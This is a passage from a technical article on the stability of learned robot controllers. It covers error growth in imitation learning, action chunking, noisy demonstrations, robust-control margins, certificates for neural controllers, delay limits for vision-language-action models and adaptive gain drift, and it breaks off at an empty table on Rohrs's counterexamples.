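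Imitation can destabilise a plant that is stable without control. In plant A, when no control is applied, a positive x₁ drives x₂ down, and x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The demonstrated action −0.6x₂ cancels this pull. The expert compensates by responding to x₁, but that response never appears in the demonstrations. Applying no control would be safe in both plants, but it would not reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

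In the full construction, half of the demonstrations start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there causes the initial deviation of x₁ from zero. The expert makes no such error, so it never demonstrates how to correct the deviation.

The argument depends on the plant being unknown to the learner. If the plant were known, the learner could consider only policies that stabilise it. The argument also depends on the policy being simple. The theorem does not apply to a policy that alternates between a = −1.4 and a = 0.9, because its response depends on the time as well as the state. This policy brings x₁ to zero within two steps in either plant, though it can multiply the deviation by as much as 2.3 before then.

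Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on their construction in simulation. During training, ordinary imitation's validation loss fell while its execution error rose. Even random actions did better than every learned policy, because the plant by itself damps their effects.

When the plant may be unstable by itself, the error can grow as fast as 2^T · ε_n, up to a fixed ceiling, whatever the learning algorithm or type of policy, even if the policy has memory or randomness. The proof applies only when the state has enough dimensions (37 for a run of 50 steps). Like the worst-case margins in the next section, these results describe the worst plant in a family. They rule out a general guarantee based on low imitation error alone, but they don't show that errors grow exponentially on a typical robot.

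### How action chunks can restore stability

Executing a chunk of actions open-loop, without using new observations, gives up feedback for a while, which engineers usually try to avoid. According to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the best robot policies from reinforcement learning and model predictive control (which repeatedly recomputes a plan from a model) replan as fast as possible. Deliberately long open-loop execution is mostly limited to imitation learning.

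Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explained this preference through stability. If the plant is stable by itself but the learned policy's reactions are not trustworthy, reacting less often can help. Their condition on the length ℓ of the executed chunk is

ℓ > log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ)

Here C and ρ are the plant's stability constants, L limits how quickly the policy's action changes with the state, and poly(L, C) is a polynomial in L and C. Roughly speaking, the policy reacts to the current deviation when it computes a new chunk, which may enlarge the deviation by some factor G. The policy does not react again while the chunk runs, and the plant shrinks the deviation by the factor ρ at each of the chunk's ℓ steps. The loop is stable if G · ρ^ℓ is less than 1. With G = 10, a chunk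 of 11 steps is long enough if ρ = 0.8, but it takes 45 steps if ρ = 0.95, and no chunk is long enough if ρ = 1.

When the condition holds, the squared deviation over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared imitation error, however long the run is. The theorem also assumes that the chunks come from a policy that stabilises some imagined plant, which need not resemble the real one. Zhang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because ordinary training does not enforce it.

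What matters is how many actions a policy executes before taking a new observation, so the lower bound still applies to one that predicts 16 actions but executes only the first. In simulated experiments on hanging up a tool, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of predicted actions had only a small effect. The policies saw the full state and imitated a deterministic expert, so hidden information or inconsistent demonstrations cannot explain the gain.

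Robot arms often have inner controllers that drive the gripper towards a commanded position. Zhang and colleagues argue that these controllers give the policy a stable system to control. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without this kind of stability, chunking made performance much worse.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation. They compared chunked policies with delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, policies that used the latest observation succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked policies in 89.2% and delayed policies in 94.0%. Delayed policies make a decision at every step, so shortening the sequence of decisions cannot be the whole reason chunks help.

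Using an older image helps partly because people pause during demonstrations. A demonstrator who has just grasped a drawer handle may wait for several steps before pulling, while the image stays the same. The latest image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that uses an older image can learn when the pause should end.

The other reason is that older observations contain less of the policy's own accumulated error. Lazzati and colleagues analysed plants in which the gap between two runs grows at each step by no more than the gap between their actions, and policies whose actions change no faster than the state. If the policy reacts at every step, the gap can double each time, growing by a factor of 2^T over T steps. If all k actions in a chunk depend on the same earlier state, the gap grows by a factor of at most k + 1 per chunk, or (k+1)^(T/k) in total. For T = 50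 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about 10¹⁵ to about 161,000. Delayed policies have the same upper bound. The result does not require the plant to shrink errors, but its guarantee is much weaker than that of Zhang and colleagues.

Delay did not fully explain why chunked policies succeeded. On the tool-hanging task, delayed policies succeeded in 51.6% of runs and chunked policies in 75.2%. Choosing a delay at random at each step raised the delayed policies' success rate to 71.8%, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to combining several predictors. The same pattern appeared in three tasks on a real arm. All of these experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second, and at 50 to 60 the delayed policies no longer matched the chunked ones. Since chunks can help for several reasons, their success on robot arms is not evidence that the plant shrinks errors.

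### Measuring what happens to an injected error

In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each chosen state, Goyal added a random error to the movement part of one action, usually about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, and compared the result with an undisturbed run. In the open-loop test, the simulator replayed the remaining actions unchanged. In the closed-loop test, available for ten of the tasks, the policy replanned at every step, and both runs used the same random numbers so that the policy's own randomness could not make them diverge. Six of these ten tasks each used a policy trained only on that task, and the other four used GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA.

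Goyal injected eight errors per state and fitted an exponential rate to the gap between the runs over the next 24 steps. A state counted as unstable if the fitted rate meant the gap at least doubled over those steps, and as stable if it meant the gap at least halved. In both cases, the rate also had to be statistically distinguishable from zero. All other states counted as unresolved.

In the open-loop test, at most 5.5% of the states in any set were stable, between 3.2% and 31.3% were unstable, and most were unresolved. The table gives the shares for states taken from demonstrations and the results of fitting the same runs over only their first 8 steps.

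| Task | Stable, 24 steps | Unstable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps | Unstable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 69.7% |
| Hanging up a tool | 1.4% | 31.3% | 1.2% | 65.6% |
| Making coffee | 5.5% | 18.4% | 5.2% | 42.0% |
| Opening a cabinet | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.3% | 74.4% |

The window length matters so much because the gap grows mostly in the first few steps and then levels off. A deviation that triples within five steps and then stays constant counts as unstable over 8 steps but as unresolved over 24. It does not count as stable over either window because it never shrinks. The share of unstable states therefore means little unless the window length is given, but stable states are rare regardless of the window.

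Replanning seldom helped the robot recover. In the closed-loop test, Goyal found only 3 to 88 stable states per task, compared with hundreds that were not stable. Where an error grew in open loop, replanning often stopped it from clearly growing but almost never made it clearly shrink. The expert may well correct such errors, but a policy that has only copied the expert's actions along the expert's own path has had little chance to learn how.

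These measurements don't refute the chunking theorem, because the constant C allows an error to grow at first, and a plant that shrinks errors slowly would appear as unresolved. But slow shrinkage makes the theorem much less useful. If the plant takes more than 24 steps to halve an error, and each new chunk can enlarge it tenfold, the rough condition above requires chunks of at least 80 steps. Goyal's single-task policies produced chunks of 8 steps. The type of command could also explain part of the levelling-off. An error in a commanded displacement persists, as it does for the shelf robot, whereas the next command can correct an error in an absolute position.

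All the measurements come from simulation, where contact between the gripper and an object may enlarge or absorb errors differently than it does on a real robot. Each run also contained only one injected error, while a real policy makes a new one at every decision. Goyal suggests that very short chunks might repeatedly expose the robot to the early phase of fast growth, but runs with a single error cannot show whether such errors add up or partly cancel. The injected errors affected only the gripper's commanded movement through space, not its rotation. Finally, a growing deviation does not always make a task fail. A robot that puts a cup down a centimetre too far to the left has still put it on the table.

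### Training on perturbed states

If neither the plant nor the policy reliably shrinks errors, developers can change the demonstrations. In the example with plants A and B, a random push on u₁ during a demonstration moves x₁ away from zero. The expert's response then reveals which plant is being controlled, because the response includes the term −1.4x₁ for one plant and 0.9x₁ for the other.

Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee. In some demonstrations, the robot adds random noise to each action before executing it, but the recording keeps the action the expert intended. The policy then learns by ordinary imitation from these demonstrations and others without noise. If the plant, the expert and the policy are smooth, and the closed loop under the expert is stable, the squared deviation over a run of T steps is at most a constant times (T/σ²) times the squared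 imitation error on the mixed data. Here σ is the size of the noise, which must stay below a limit set by the smoothness. The bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially, and it holds even if the plant is unstable by itself.

The noise does not need to reach every possible state, because it enters the plant through the actions, just as the policy's errors do. It therefore spreads the demonstrations most in the directions where the loop amplifies errors most. Simchowitz and colleagues proved a related result, that ordinary imitation avoids exponential error growth even without added noise if the demonstrations are already sufficiently varied.

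On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues added noise that changed each joint command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies that learned the expert's intended actions improved, while policies that learned the noisy actions failed badly. In theory, using only noisy demonstrations can leave an error that better training cannot remove, because the noise shifts the robot away from the path it is supposed to learn. In practice, the exact mixture of noisy and noise-free demonstrations made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

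With one round of data collection, this method performed about as well on HalfCheetah as DAgger and DART, which adapts its noise to the policy's errors. On a simulated humanoid, the two older methods were sometimes worse, partly because DAgger collected data from runs where the learned policy performed poorly. Noise also improved success on the tool-hanging task, where chunking already worked.

The experts in these experiments were trained policies in a simulator, which respond to every disturbance immediately and consistently, while a person steering a robot reacts later and less predictably. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots, and their proof requires smoothness, which fails when a gripper suddenly makes or loses contact. Goyal also recommends training on perturbed states, but the single-task policies in that study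 were not trained this way or compared with policies that were. Repeating the injection test on policies trained with and without noisy demonstrations would show whether the training makes errors shrink.

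## Robustness margins and the limits on every controller

Noisy demonstrations can teach a policy to correct its errors on the plant used for the recordings, but they don't guarantee that it will work on the same robot with a heavier load or worn wheels. In robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with inexact models, the engineer specifies the set of plants that the real one might be and proves the required property for every plant in it. Doyle's optimal controller had a margin of only 5.6% because it was designed for a single plant.

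### Proving stability for a set of plants

Take a plant that is unstable by itself, with a simple controller:

x(t+1) = 1.2 · x(t) + b · u(t), u(t) = −0.7 · x(t)

Without control, the deviation x grows by 20% per step. The strength of the plant's response to commands is b, which is nominally 1. The two equations together give x(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.7b) · x(t), so the loop is stable for every constant b between 0.286 and 3.14.

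This calculation is exact, but it assumes b is constant. A real motor may respond differently from one step to the next, lag behind its command, or respond less than proportionally to large commands. The small-gain theorem covers all of these errors. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Under the theorem, two stable systems that feed each other form a stable loop if the product of their gains is below 1, because any signal that travels round the loop comes back smaller.

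To apply the theorem, let w be the difference between the plant's real and expected responses to a command. Then x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). The nominal loop turns w into the command u, and the model error turns u back into w. If w stays at 1, x settles at 2 and u at −1.4. No other signal w produces a larger ratio of the size of u to the size of w, so the gain of the nominal loop is 1.4. The full loop is therefore stable whenever the gain of the model error is below 1/1.4 = 0.714. For a constant b, the model error is (b − 1) · u, so the certified range for b is 0.286 to 1.714.

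The lower limit is exact, but the upper limit is far too cautious for a constant b. At b = 1.714 the factor 1.2 − 0.7b is zero, so the deviation disappears in a single step. The test still has to exclude this value because the theorem uses only the size of an error, and an equally large error in the other direction, b = 0.286, stops the deviation from shrinking.

In return, the certificate covers errors that the exact calculation misses. Suppose the plant adds 1.5 times the command to its expected response. If this extra response is immediate, b is 2.5 and the deviation shrinks to 55% of its size at each step. If it comes one step late, the loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 1.05x(t−1), and the deviation oscillates and grows by about 2.5% per step. An engineer who had checked only constant values of b up to 3.14 would expect the loop to be stable in both cases.

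When the plant has more than one state, errors that vary over time can also destabilize a system that would be stable under each error held fixed. Suppose x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ at every odd step, and the two states swap roles at every even step. Under either rule alone, every deviation dies out, but alternating between them eventually multiplies the deviation by about 4.5 every two steps. A small-gain certificate rules out such instability for all errors within its bound.

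### H-infinity design, structured errors and quadratic constraints

For a linear system, the gain in the theorem is the largest amplification of a sine wave at any frequency. This is the H-infinity norm, and the goal of H-infinity design is to find the controller that minimizes it. For the plant above, that controller is u = −1.2x. It lowers the gain from 1.4 to 1.2, so the loop tolerates any error with a gain below 0.833. For constant b, the certified range is 0.167 to 1.833, which is also the exact range. However, the old controller tolerated larger constant values of b, up to 3.14.

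When a robot has several separate sources of error, a single bound on the total error can be stricter than necessary. For example, a mobile robot's wheels may slip and its arm may carry an unexpected load. Suppose wheel slip disturbs the arm tenfold, the arm does not disturb the wheels, and neither error feeds back on itself. The errors then form no feedback loop of their own, so they cannot destabilise the system, however large they are. A test that lumps them together gives a gain of 10 and allows only errors below 0.1, because it includes a nonexistent error in which the arm's motion makes the wheels slip. Structured uncertainty avoids this by modelling each error separately, where it occurs. The structured singular value, written μ, is the inverse of the size of the smallest error of the permitted form that destabilises the loop. Computing μ exactly is often intractable, so engineers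 usually compute bounds on it.

Integral quadratic constraints can describe other properties of an error as well as its size. Each constraint is an inequality on a sum, over time, of squares and products of a component's input v and output w. For example, if the component's gain is below α, the sum of α²v² − w² is never negative. A stability proof can then use these inequalities instead of the component's exact equation.

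### A neural network as a linear system with bounded blocks

A neural network consists mostly of weighted sums, which are linear. Its only nonlinear parts are the activation functions, such as the ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and zero for negative ones. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, write the network as linear equations connected to a list of activation functions. Engineers have long written uncertain plants in the same form, with the unknown errors in place of the activations. The analysis then replaces the exact shape of each activation with an inequality. A ReLU's output w always lies between zero and its input v, so w · (v − w) is never negative.

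Calafiore and El Ghaoui test their method on the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t). A simplified version of their controller has two units:

u = −0.7 · φ(x) + 0.7 · φ(−x)

Here φ is a leaky ReLU, which returns half of a negative input instead of zero. The network computes u = −1.05x, which shrinks the deviation to 15% of its previous value at each step. The inequality guarantees only that each unit's output lies between half its input and all of it. So u lies between −0.7x and −1.4x, and the next deviation lies between 0.5x and −0.2x. In the worst case the deviation halves at every step, so the loop is stable.

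With ordinary ReLUs the same network computes exactly u = −0.7x, the stable controller from before, but the test fails. The inequality allows both units to output zero at once, in which case the robot would apply no control and the deviation would grow by 20%. In the real network, both units output zero only when x is zero, because otherwise either x or −x is positive. Calafiore and El Ghaoui acknowledge that such tests can be too cautious for ReLUs when the plant is unstable by itself, and they suggest adding information about which units are active together.

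In larger systems, a computer searches for a matrix P such that the Lyapunov function xᵀPx decreases whenever the inequalities hold. For a fixed controller, this is a linear matrix inequality, a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. Designing the controller and the proof together is much harder, because the unknowns in the controller are multiplied by the unknowns in the proof.

### Recent certificates for neural controllers

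Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, trained a network with 2 internal states and 16 activation functions to control a flexible rod on a moving cart. They required a disk margin, which allows the strength and timing of the loop's response to change together. A loop that tolerates a large change in either one alone may become unstable after a tiny change in both, so separate margins can mislead. The required margin covers any gain from 0.70 to 1.43, or a phase lag of 20 degrees. After each reinforcement learning step, the algorithm searches for a certificate and, if it finds none, moves the network's parameters to nearby values for which one exists.

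The certified network earned a reward of about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 1,500 for a linear controller with the same guaranteed margin and about 3,000 for networks trained without any margin. Requiring the margin therefore reduced the neural controller's reward by about a quarter, but it still earned much more than the linear controller. The proof used a two-state model of a rigid rod, while the simulated rod could bend and had four states. The guarantee extends to the flexible rod only if its bending stays within the errors that the disk margin allows.

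When a method uses quadratic constraints for every part of the loop, the region it certifies can be very small. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, used them only for the unknown part of the plant. For the known equations of an inverted pendulum and a network with 8 hidden units, they used α,β-CROWN, a program that divides the range of states into pieces and bounds the result on each piece. They proved dissipativity, which generalises the Lyapunov argument to loops with disturbances by letting an energy-like function of the state rise, but never by more than the disturbance supplies.

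In one experiment, the plant's response could differ from the command by up to 25% at any instant. The older method certified stability over an area of 0.80 (in radians times radians per second) in about two seconds, while the new one certified an area of 8.1 in almost two hours. In a second experiment, with an unknown torque of up to a tenth of the motor's limit, the certified area grew 78-fold, from 0.16 to 12.5. Most of this gain came from better checking, since the new method certified 51 times the old area before any further training.

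In the second experiment, the guarantee includes a loose bound on how strongly the torque affects the pendulum. Under a constant torque at the limit, this bound would allow a typical deviation of 7.5, in radians and radians per second combined. The proof that the pendulum never leaves the certified region is more informative. In the first experiment, the 25% error bound covers every constant gain from 0.75 to 1.25 and gains that change over time. It does not cover delays, because a delayed response can be large when the current command is zero, which violates the bound.

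*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) certifies a larger system, a quadrotor model with ten states. The paper proves contraction, meaning that any two runs approach each other exponentially, much like the incremental stability in the analysis of action chunks. One network with two layers of 32 neurons computed the commands, and another of the same size defined how the distance between runs is measured. Training took 644 seconds. The certified region spans 20 metres in each direction, speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Within it, the distance between runs halves about every seven seconds.

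This result holds only if the runs stay inside the region, which the certificate does not prove. The result also sets no limit on the commands. In simulation, some runs left the region and returned. The paper also gives a simple but strict condition that guarantees a run stays inside. For a quadrotor hovering in the middle of the region, the condition covers initial position errors of only about 5.5 centimetres. The true safe range may be much larger, because the condition relies on a crude conversion between the learned distance and ordinary distance.

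All these controllers are tiny compared with a VLA, and the proofs also need equations for the plant and for what the controller measures.

### Sensitivity and the waterbed effect

Some limits hold for every controller, regardless of its size or training time. To see them, suppose the controller follows a moving target r, so that u = 0.7 · (r − x). At each frequency, the sensitivity function S gives the fraction of the target's movement that remains as tracking error, and the complementary sensitivity T gives the fraction that the plant follows. T also measures how strongly sensor errors move the plant, because a sensor error acts on the controller like a movement of the target.

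S and T always add up to 1, so they cannot both be small at the same frequency. Designers usually compromise by making S small at low frequencies, where targets move, and T small at high frequencies, where sensor noise dominates. In the example, the peak of T is 1.4, the same number as in the small-gain test. In general, for errors in the plant's response to commands, the largest relative model error that a loop is certain to tolerate is 1 divided by the peak of T.

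Bode's integral limits the compromise further. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the average of ln|S| over all frequencies is at least ln 1.2, or about 0.18, for every linear controller that stabilises it. A controller that reduces |S| at some frequencies must therefore increase it at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect. With the factor 0.7, a constant shift of the target leaves 40% of the shift as error, and a target that switches sides at every step produces an error 1.47 times as large as its movement. Raising the factor to 1.2 reduces the first error to 20% of the shift but increases the second to 2.2 times the movement.

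### Balancing a stick

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, applied the theory to a person balancing a stick on a hand. An upright stick has an unstable pole p, which means that without control its tilt eventually grows in proportion to e^(pt). They model the stick as a pendulum on a cart, with

p = √((M + m) · g / (M · l))

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, M is the mass of the arm, m is the mass of the stick and l is the stick's effective length. Because the stick's mass is not concentrated at a single point, l is two thirds of the real length and the masses need small corrections. The formula follows from the equations of motion. The hand must accelerate to stay under the stick, and a shorter stick falls over faster.

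Let τ be the total delay between a movement of the stick and the hand's response. Leong and Doyle show that

(1/π) ∫ ln|T(iω)| · p/(p² + ω²) dω ≥ p · τ

where the integral runs over all frequencies ω. The weights (1/π) · p/(p² + ω²) add up to 1, so the left side is an average of ln|T|. Its largest value cannot be below its average, so the peak of T is at least e^(pτ). The bound also has a simple interpretation. A tilt that begins now grows by about e^(pτ) before any response to it can take effect.

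With the masses that Leong and Doyle assume, a 1-metre stick has a pole of about 3.9 per second. If the delay is 0.3 seconds, which is typical for people, the peak of T is at least 3.2, so the model error that a linear controller is guaranteed to tolerate is at most 31%. For a 0.25-metre stick, the pole is 7.8 per second and the peak is at least 10.3, so the limit falls to 9.7%. An actual controller may tolerate much less.

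The bound also depends on where the sensor looks. If a person watches a point below the effective length, the stick can sway while that point stays almost still, and the bound includes an extra factor, (p + q)/|p − q|, where q = √(g/(l − l₀)) and l₀ is the height of the watched point. For a 1-metre stick watched a third of the way up, this raises the minimum peak from 3.2 to about 20. Balancing a long stick while looking low is therefore harder than balancing the short stick while watching its tip, which readers can confirm with an extendable pointer.

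Motor strength sets another limit that no controller can remove. If |u| cannot exceed 1 in the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), a deviation of 5 grows by 1 per step without control, and the strongest command exactly cancels this growth. Recovery from any larger deviation is impossible, so stability from every starting state can be proved only for a model that omits the motor's limit.

### What learned controllers did in 2021

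In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether such limits also show up in learned controllers. In their simulation, a camera tracked a 1-metre pole on a cart. They lowered the highest point the camera could track by making the top of the pole invisible. They compared a reinforcement learning controller, which received the last 200 position estimates, with an H-infinity controller based on a model fitted to data. The table gives the share of runs in which each controller kept the pole up for ten seconds, with reinforcement learning first.

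| Visible height | Exact position | Depth camera | Colour camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% / 76% | 100% / 66% | 58% / 35% |
| 0.9 m | 100% / 57% | 99% / 41% | 1% / 31% |
| 0.8 m | 100% / 26% | 69% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Both controllers did worse as the visible point moved down, especially with noisier images, as the theory predicts. By the formula that Xu and colleagues use, the minimum peak of T rises from about 2.1 at a height of 0.9 metres to 3.9 at 0.7 metres. The bottom left cell needs another explanation, because the limit concerns the amplification of errors and does not rule out success with exact measurements. Xu and colleagues suspect that in hard control problems only nearly optimal policies earn a useful reward, which would slow learning. The H-infinity controller balanced the pole well from small starting angles but failed almost at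 once from larger ones, where its linear model was no longer accurate enough.

### How old a large model's information is

Large robot models also add delays. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured them on a real robot running π0.5, a successor of π0. An image was about 50 milliseconds old when it reached the computer, the model needed 62 milliseconds, and the motors took another 15 to respond. The total was about 127 milliseconds, not counting data preparation, network transfer and queueing. Wu and colleagues made the model almost three times as fast, at 22 milliseconds, by reducing its internal refinement from ten steps to two. The total delay fell by only about a third, to 88 milliseconds.

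Other systems have similar or longer delays. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) reports end-to-end delays of 122 to 140 milliseconds. In *vla.cpp* (2026), the round trip for the same small VLA ranged from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds, depending on the hardware and software.

Action chunks make the information older still. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the information's average age as (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and L is the computing delay in steps. At 20 actions per second, with five actions per chunk and a delay of 100 milliseconds, the average action relies on an image 200 milliseconds old and the last one on an image 300 milliseconds old. Camera and motor delays add to both figures. The human delay of 0.3 seconds is therefore realistic for a VLA too.

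The table applies the stick-balancing limit to these delays. Each cell gives the minimum peak of T and, in brackets, the largest model error that a linear controller could be guaranteed to tolerate.

| Delay | Example | 1 m stick | 0.25 m stick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 ms | joint sensors and motors on Wu and colleagues' robot | 1.18 (85%) | 1.38 (72%) |
| 88 ms | the same robot with a camera and the faster model | 1.41 (71%) | 1.98 (50%) |
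| 127 ms | the same robot with the original model | 1.64 (61%) | 2.70 (37%) |
| 300 ms | the last action of a chunk | 3.22 (31%) | 10.3 (9.7%) |

The limit applies to every linear controller, including those that predict the future. VLASH, one of the methods compared in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), uses the actions already under way to estimate where the robot will be when the new ones start. This corrects for the robot's own planned motion, but it cannot account for a push that occurs after the camera takes its image.

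Unlike an arm balancing a stick, most robot arms, such as one reaching for a cup, stay where they are when commands stop. They have no unstable pole, so the limit from e^(pτ) does not constrain them. Delay still reduces their margin. The shelf robot's gain margin of 4 falls to 2 if its observations are one step old, and to 1.24 if they are two steps old. With a delay of three steps, the robot swings back and forth with growing amplitude. A controller that responds more weakly restores the margin here, but the robot approaches its target more slowly. An unstable plant limits how far the response can be weakened, because it falls over if the controller responds too weakly.

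A slow response also lowers success when objects move. Wen and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation with targets that moved at 10 centimetres per second. A computing delay of 100 milliseconds cut success at placing a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%, but success at grasping a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success by only a few percentage points. Success fell partly because the robot stood still while the model computed. Letting it continue with earlier actions restored most of the success at dropping an object into a moving basket and at opening a moving drawer. Placing a bowl needs more precision, so the age of the image mattered more for that task.

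### What a fast inner controller changes

According to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), most VLAs produce outputs 3 to 10 times per second, while industrial robot controllers need commands at least 500 times per second. Robots use faster inner controllers to make up the difference. If an inner controller stabilises the body, the slow model acts on a plant that is already stable, and the factor e^(pτ) depends on the inner controller's short delay instead of the model's long one.

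Some inner controllers are learned. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes System 0, a whole-body controller for a humanoid robot that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The company trained it using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and reinforcement learning in simulation. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that the network has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times per second, and that the company gave no error rates. The division of labour makes balancing possible in principle, but the network is still far larger than those with robust certificates.

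A high update rate also does not guarantee a short delay. On Wu and colleagues' robot, joint readings took 26 milliseconds to reach the computer and the motors took 15 to respond. An inner controller running on that computer would have a delay of about 42 milliseconds even at 1,000 updates per second. Controllers built into the motors can avoid much of this delay.

An inner controller can only correct what its own sensors measure. Leong and Doyle suggest an experiment that shows this. A hand that shakes in front of a still head looks blurred, but a still hand looks much sharper when the head shakes at the same rate. When the head moves, the balance organs in the inner ear drive a fast reflex that moves the eyes to compensate. The reflex cannot follow a moving hand, because only the slower visual system detects the hand's motion. Similarly, a robot's joint and tilt sensors can help it recover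 from a push within milliseconds, but if someone moves the cup it is reaching for, the robot can react only as fast as its vision allows.

### Errors that the set leaves out

Contact is difficult for all these methods because it changes the plant abruptly. A gripper that pushes on a sponge and then on a metal plate may encounter a thousandfold increase in stiffness. No margin in this section is nearly that wide, and a controller conservative enough for both surfaces would hardly push on the sponge. Engineers can model free motion and contact as separate modes, but the number of mode combinations grows quickly when a hand touches an object at several points.

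Open-ended scenes pose a more basic problem because robust control needs a nominal model and a bound on how far the real system can deviate from it. Physics provides both for a pendulum, but nobody has an equation for how the image of an unfamiliar kitchen depends on everything in it. Without that equation, there is no nominal model around which to define an uncertainty set. Even where a set exists, engineers have to justify its size with measurements from the real robot.

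Outside the set, the behaviour can be arbitrarily bad. If a technician connects the motor backwards in the first example, b becomes −1. The controller u = −0.7x then pushes in the wrong direction, and the deviation grows by 90% per step instead of halving. A fixed controller keeps pushing, although a few steps of data would reveal the reversed sign.

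## Controllers that adapt while they run

An adaptive controller uses measurements taken while it runs to adjust itself to the plant, whereas a robust controller stays fixed. Take the plant dx/dt = a·x + u, where the engineer does not know a, the rate at which deviations grow without control. The fixed controller u = −6x stabilises every plant with a below 6. It fails if a is 7, and if a is 0.5 it responds more strongly than necessary, which wastes energy and amplifies sensor noise. An adaptive controller does not need the range of a in advance, because it sets its gain from measurements. But the measurements then change the gain as well as the command, and this second feedback path can also become unstable.

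### The simplest adaptive law

The simplest law raises the gain k for as long as there is any deviation:

u = −k·x, dk/dt = γ·x²

The constant γ sets how fast the controller adapts. To prove stability, choose any number k* greater than a and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ)

The first term of V changes at the rate (a − k)·x² and the second at the rate (k − k*)·x². The k terms cancel, which leaves dV/dt = −(k* − a)·x². V therefore never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without bound. Since V also cannot fall below zero, the integral of x² over all time is finite, and x must go to zero. k* appears only in the proof, and the controller needs neither k* nor a, so the same law stabilises the plant for every value of a, which no fixed gain can do.

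With a = γ = 1, a deviation that starts at 1 with k = 0 first rises to 1.41 and then dies out, while the gain k levels off at about 2.41. With a = 10, the deviation rises to about 10 before the gain is large enough to shrink it. The proof guarantees convergence but allows a large deviation at first. The final gain is also not an estimate of a, because k settles at whatever value it has reached by the time x dies out.

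The law relies on the command pushing in the right direction. With the reversed motor from the previous section, the loop becomes dx/dt = (a + k)·x, and every increase in k makes the deviation grow faster. More complex laws also search for the right sign.

### How a gain drifts until the loop fails

With a = 0 and a constant disturbance d, such as a steady wind, the system becomes dx/dt = −k·x + d. The rate of change of V is then −k*·x² + d·x, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d/k*, so the proof no longer shows that k stays bounded.

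A slow-drift approximation shows what k does instead. If k changes slowly, x has time to settle near d/k, so k grows at the rate γd²/k². Starting from zero, this gives

k ≈ (3γd²t)^(1/3)

The approximation is poor in the first few seconds and improves as the growth slows. The gain never stops rising.

In the ideal plant this does no harm, since a higher gain only reduces the effect of the wind, but real loops contain delays. If the command takes 0.1 seconds to act, the loop is stable only while k is below about 15.7 (π/2 divided by the delay). With γ = d = 1, the gain reaches this limit after about 1,290 seconds (21.5 minutes). Until then the deviation shrinks steadily, so the robot appears to be improving. Then the deviation starts to oscillate, x² grows, and the law raises k even faster.

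The time to failure is proportional to 1/d². A disturbance a tenth as large would take about 36 hours to cause failure, so a full day of testing would not reveal the problem. The failure in this example requires both the disturbance and the delay. With the delay alone and a small initial deviation, k settles far below the limit.

### Rohrs's counterexamples

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved stability for several adaptive algorithms more general than this one. The proofs assumed that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which describes how sluggishly the plant first responds to a sudden command. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues argued that no physical machine meets this assumption, because every model leaves out some of the machine's fast dynamics.

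The numbers below come from a corrected version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The designer's model of the plant is 2/(s + 1), a simple lag of one second. The real plant has an extra factor of 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which adds a much faster, well-damped response. The controller adjusts one gain on the measured output and another on the reference signal to make the plant imitate a reference model, 3/(s + 3). With fixed gains, the real loop would stay stable until the feedback gain exceeded about 17. The adaptive loop started with a feedback gain of 0.65, well below that limit.

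| Reference signal | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
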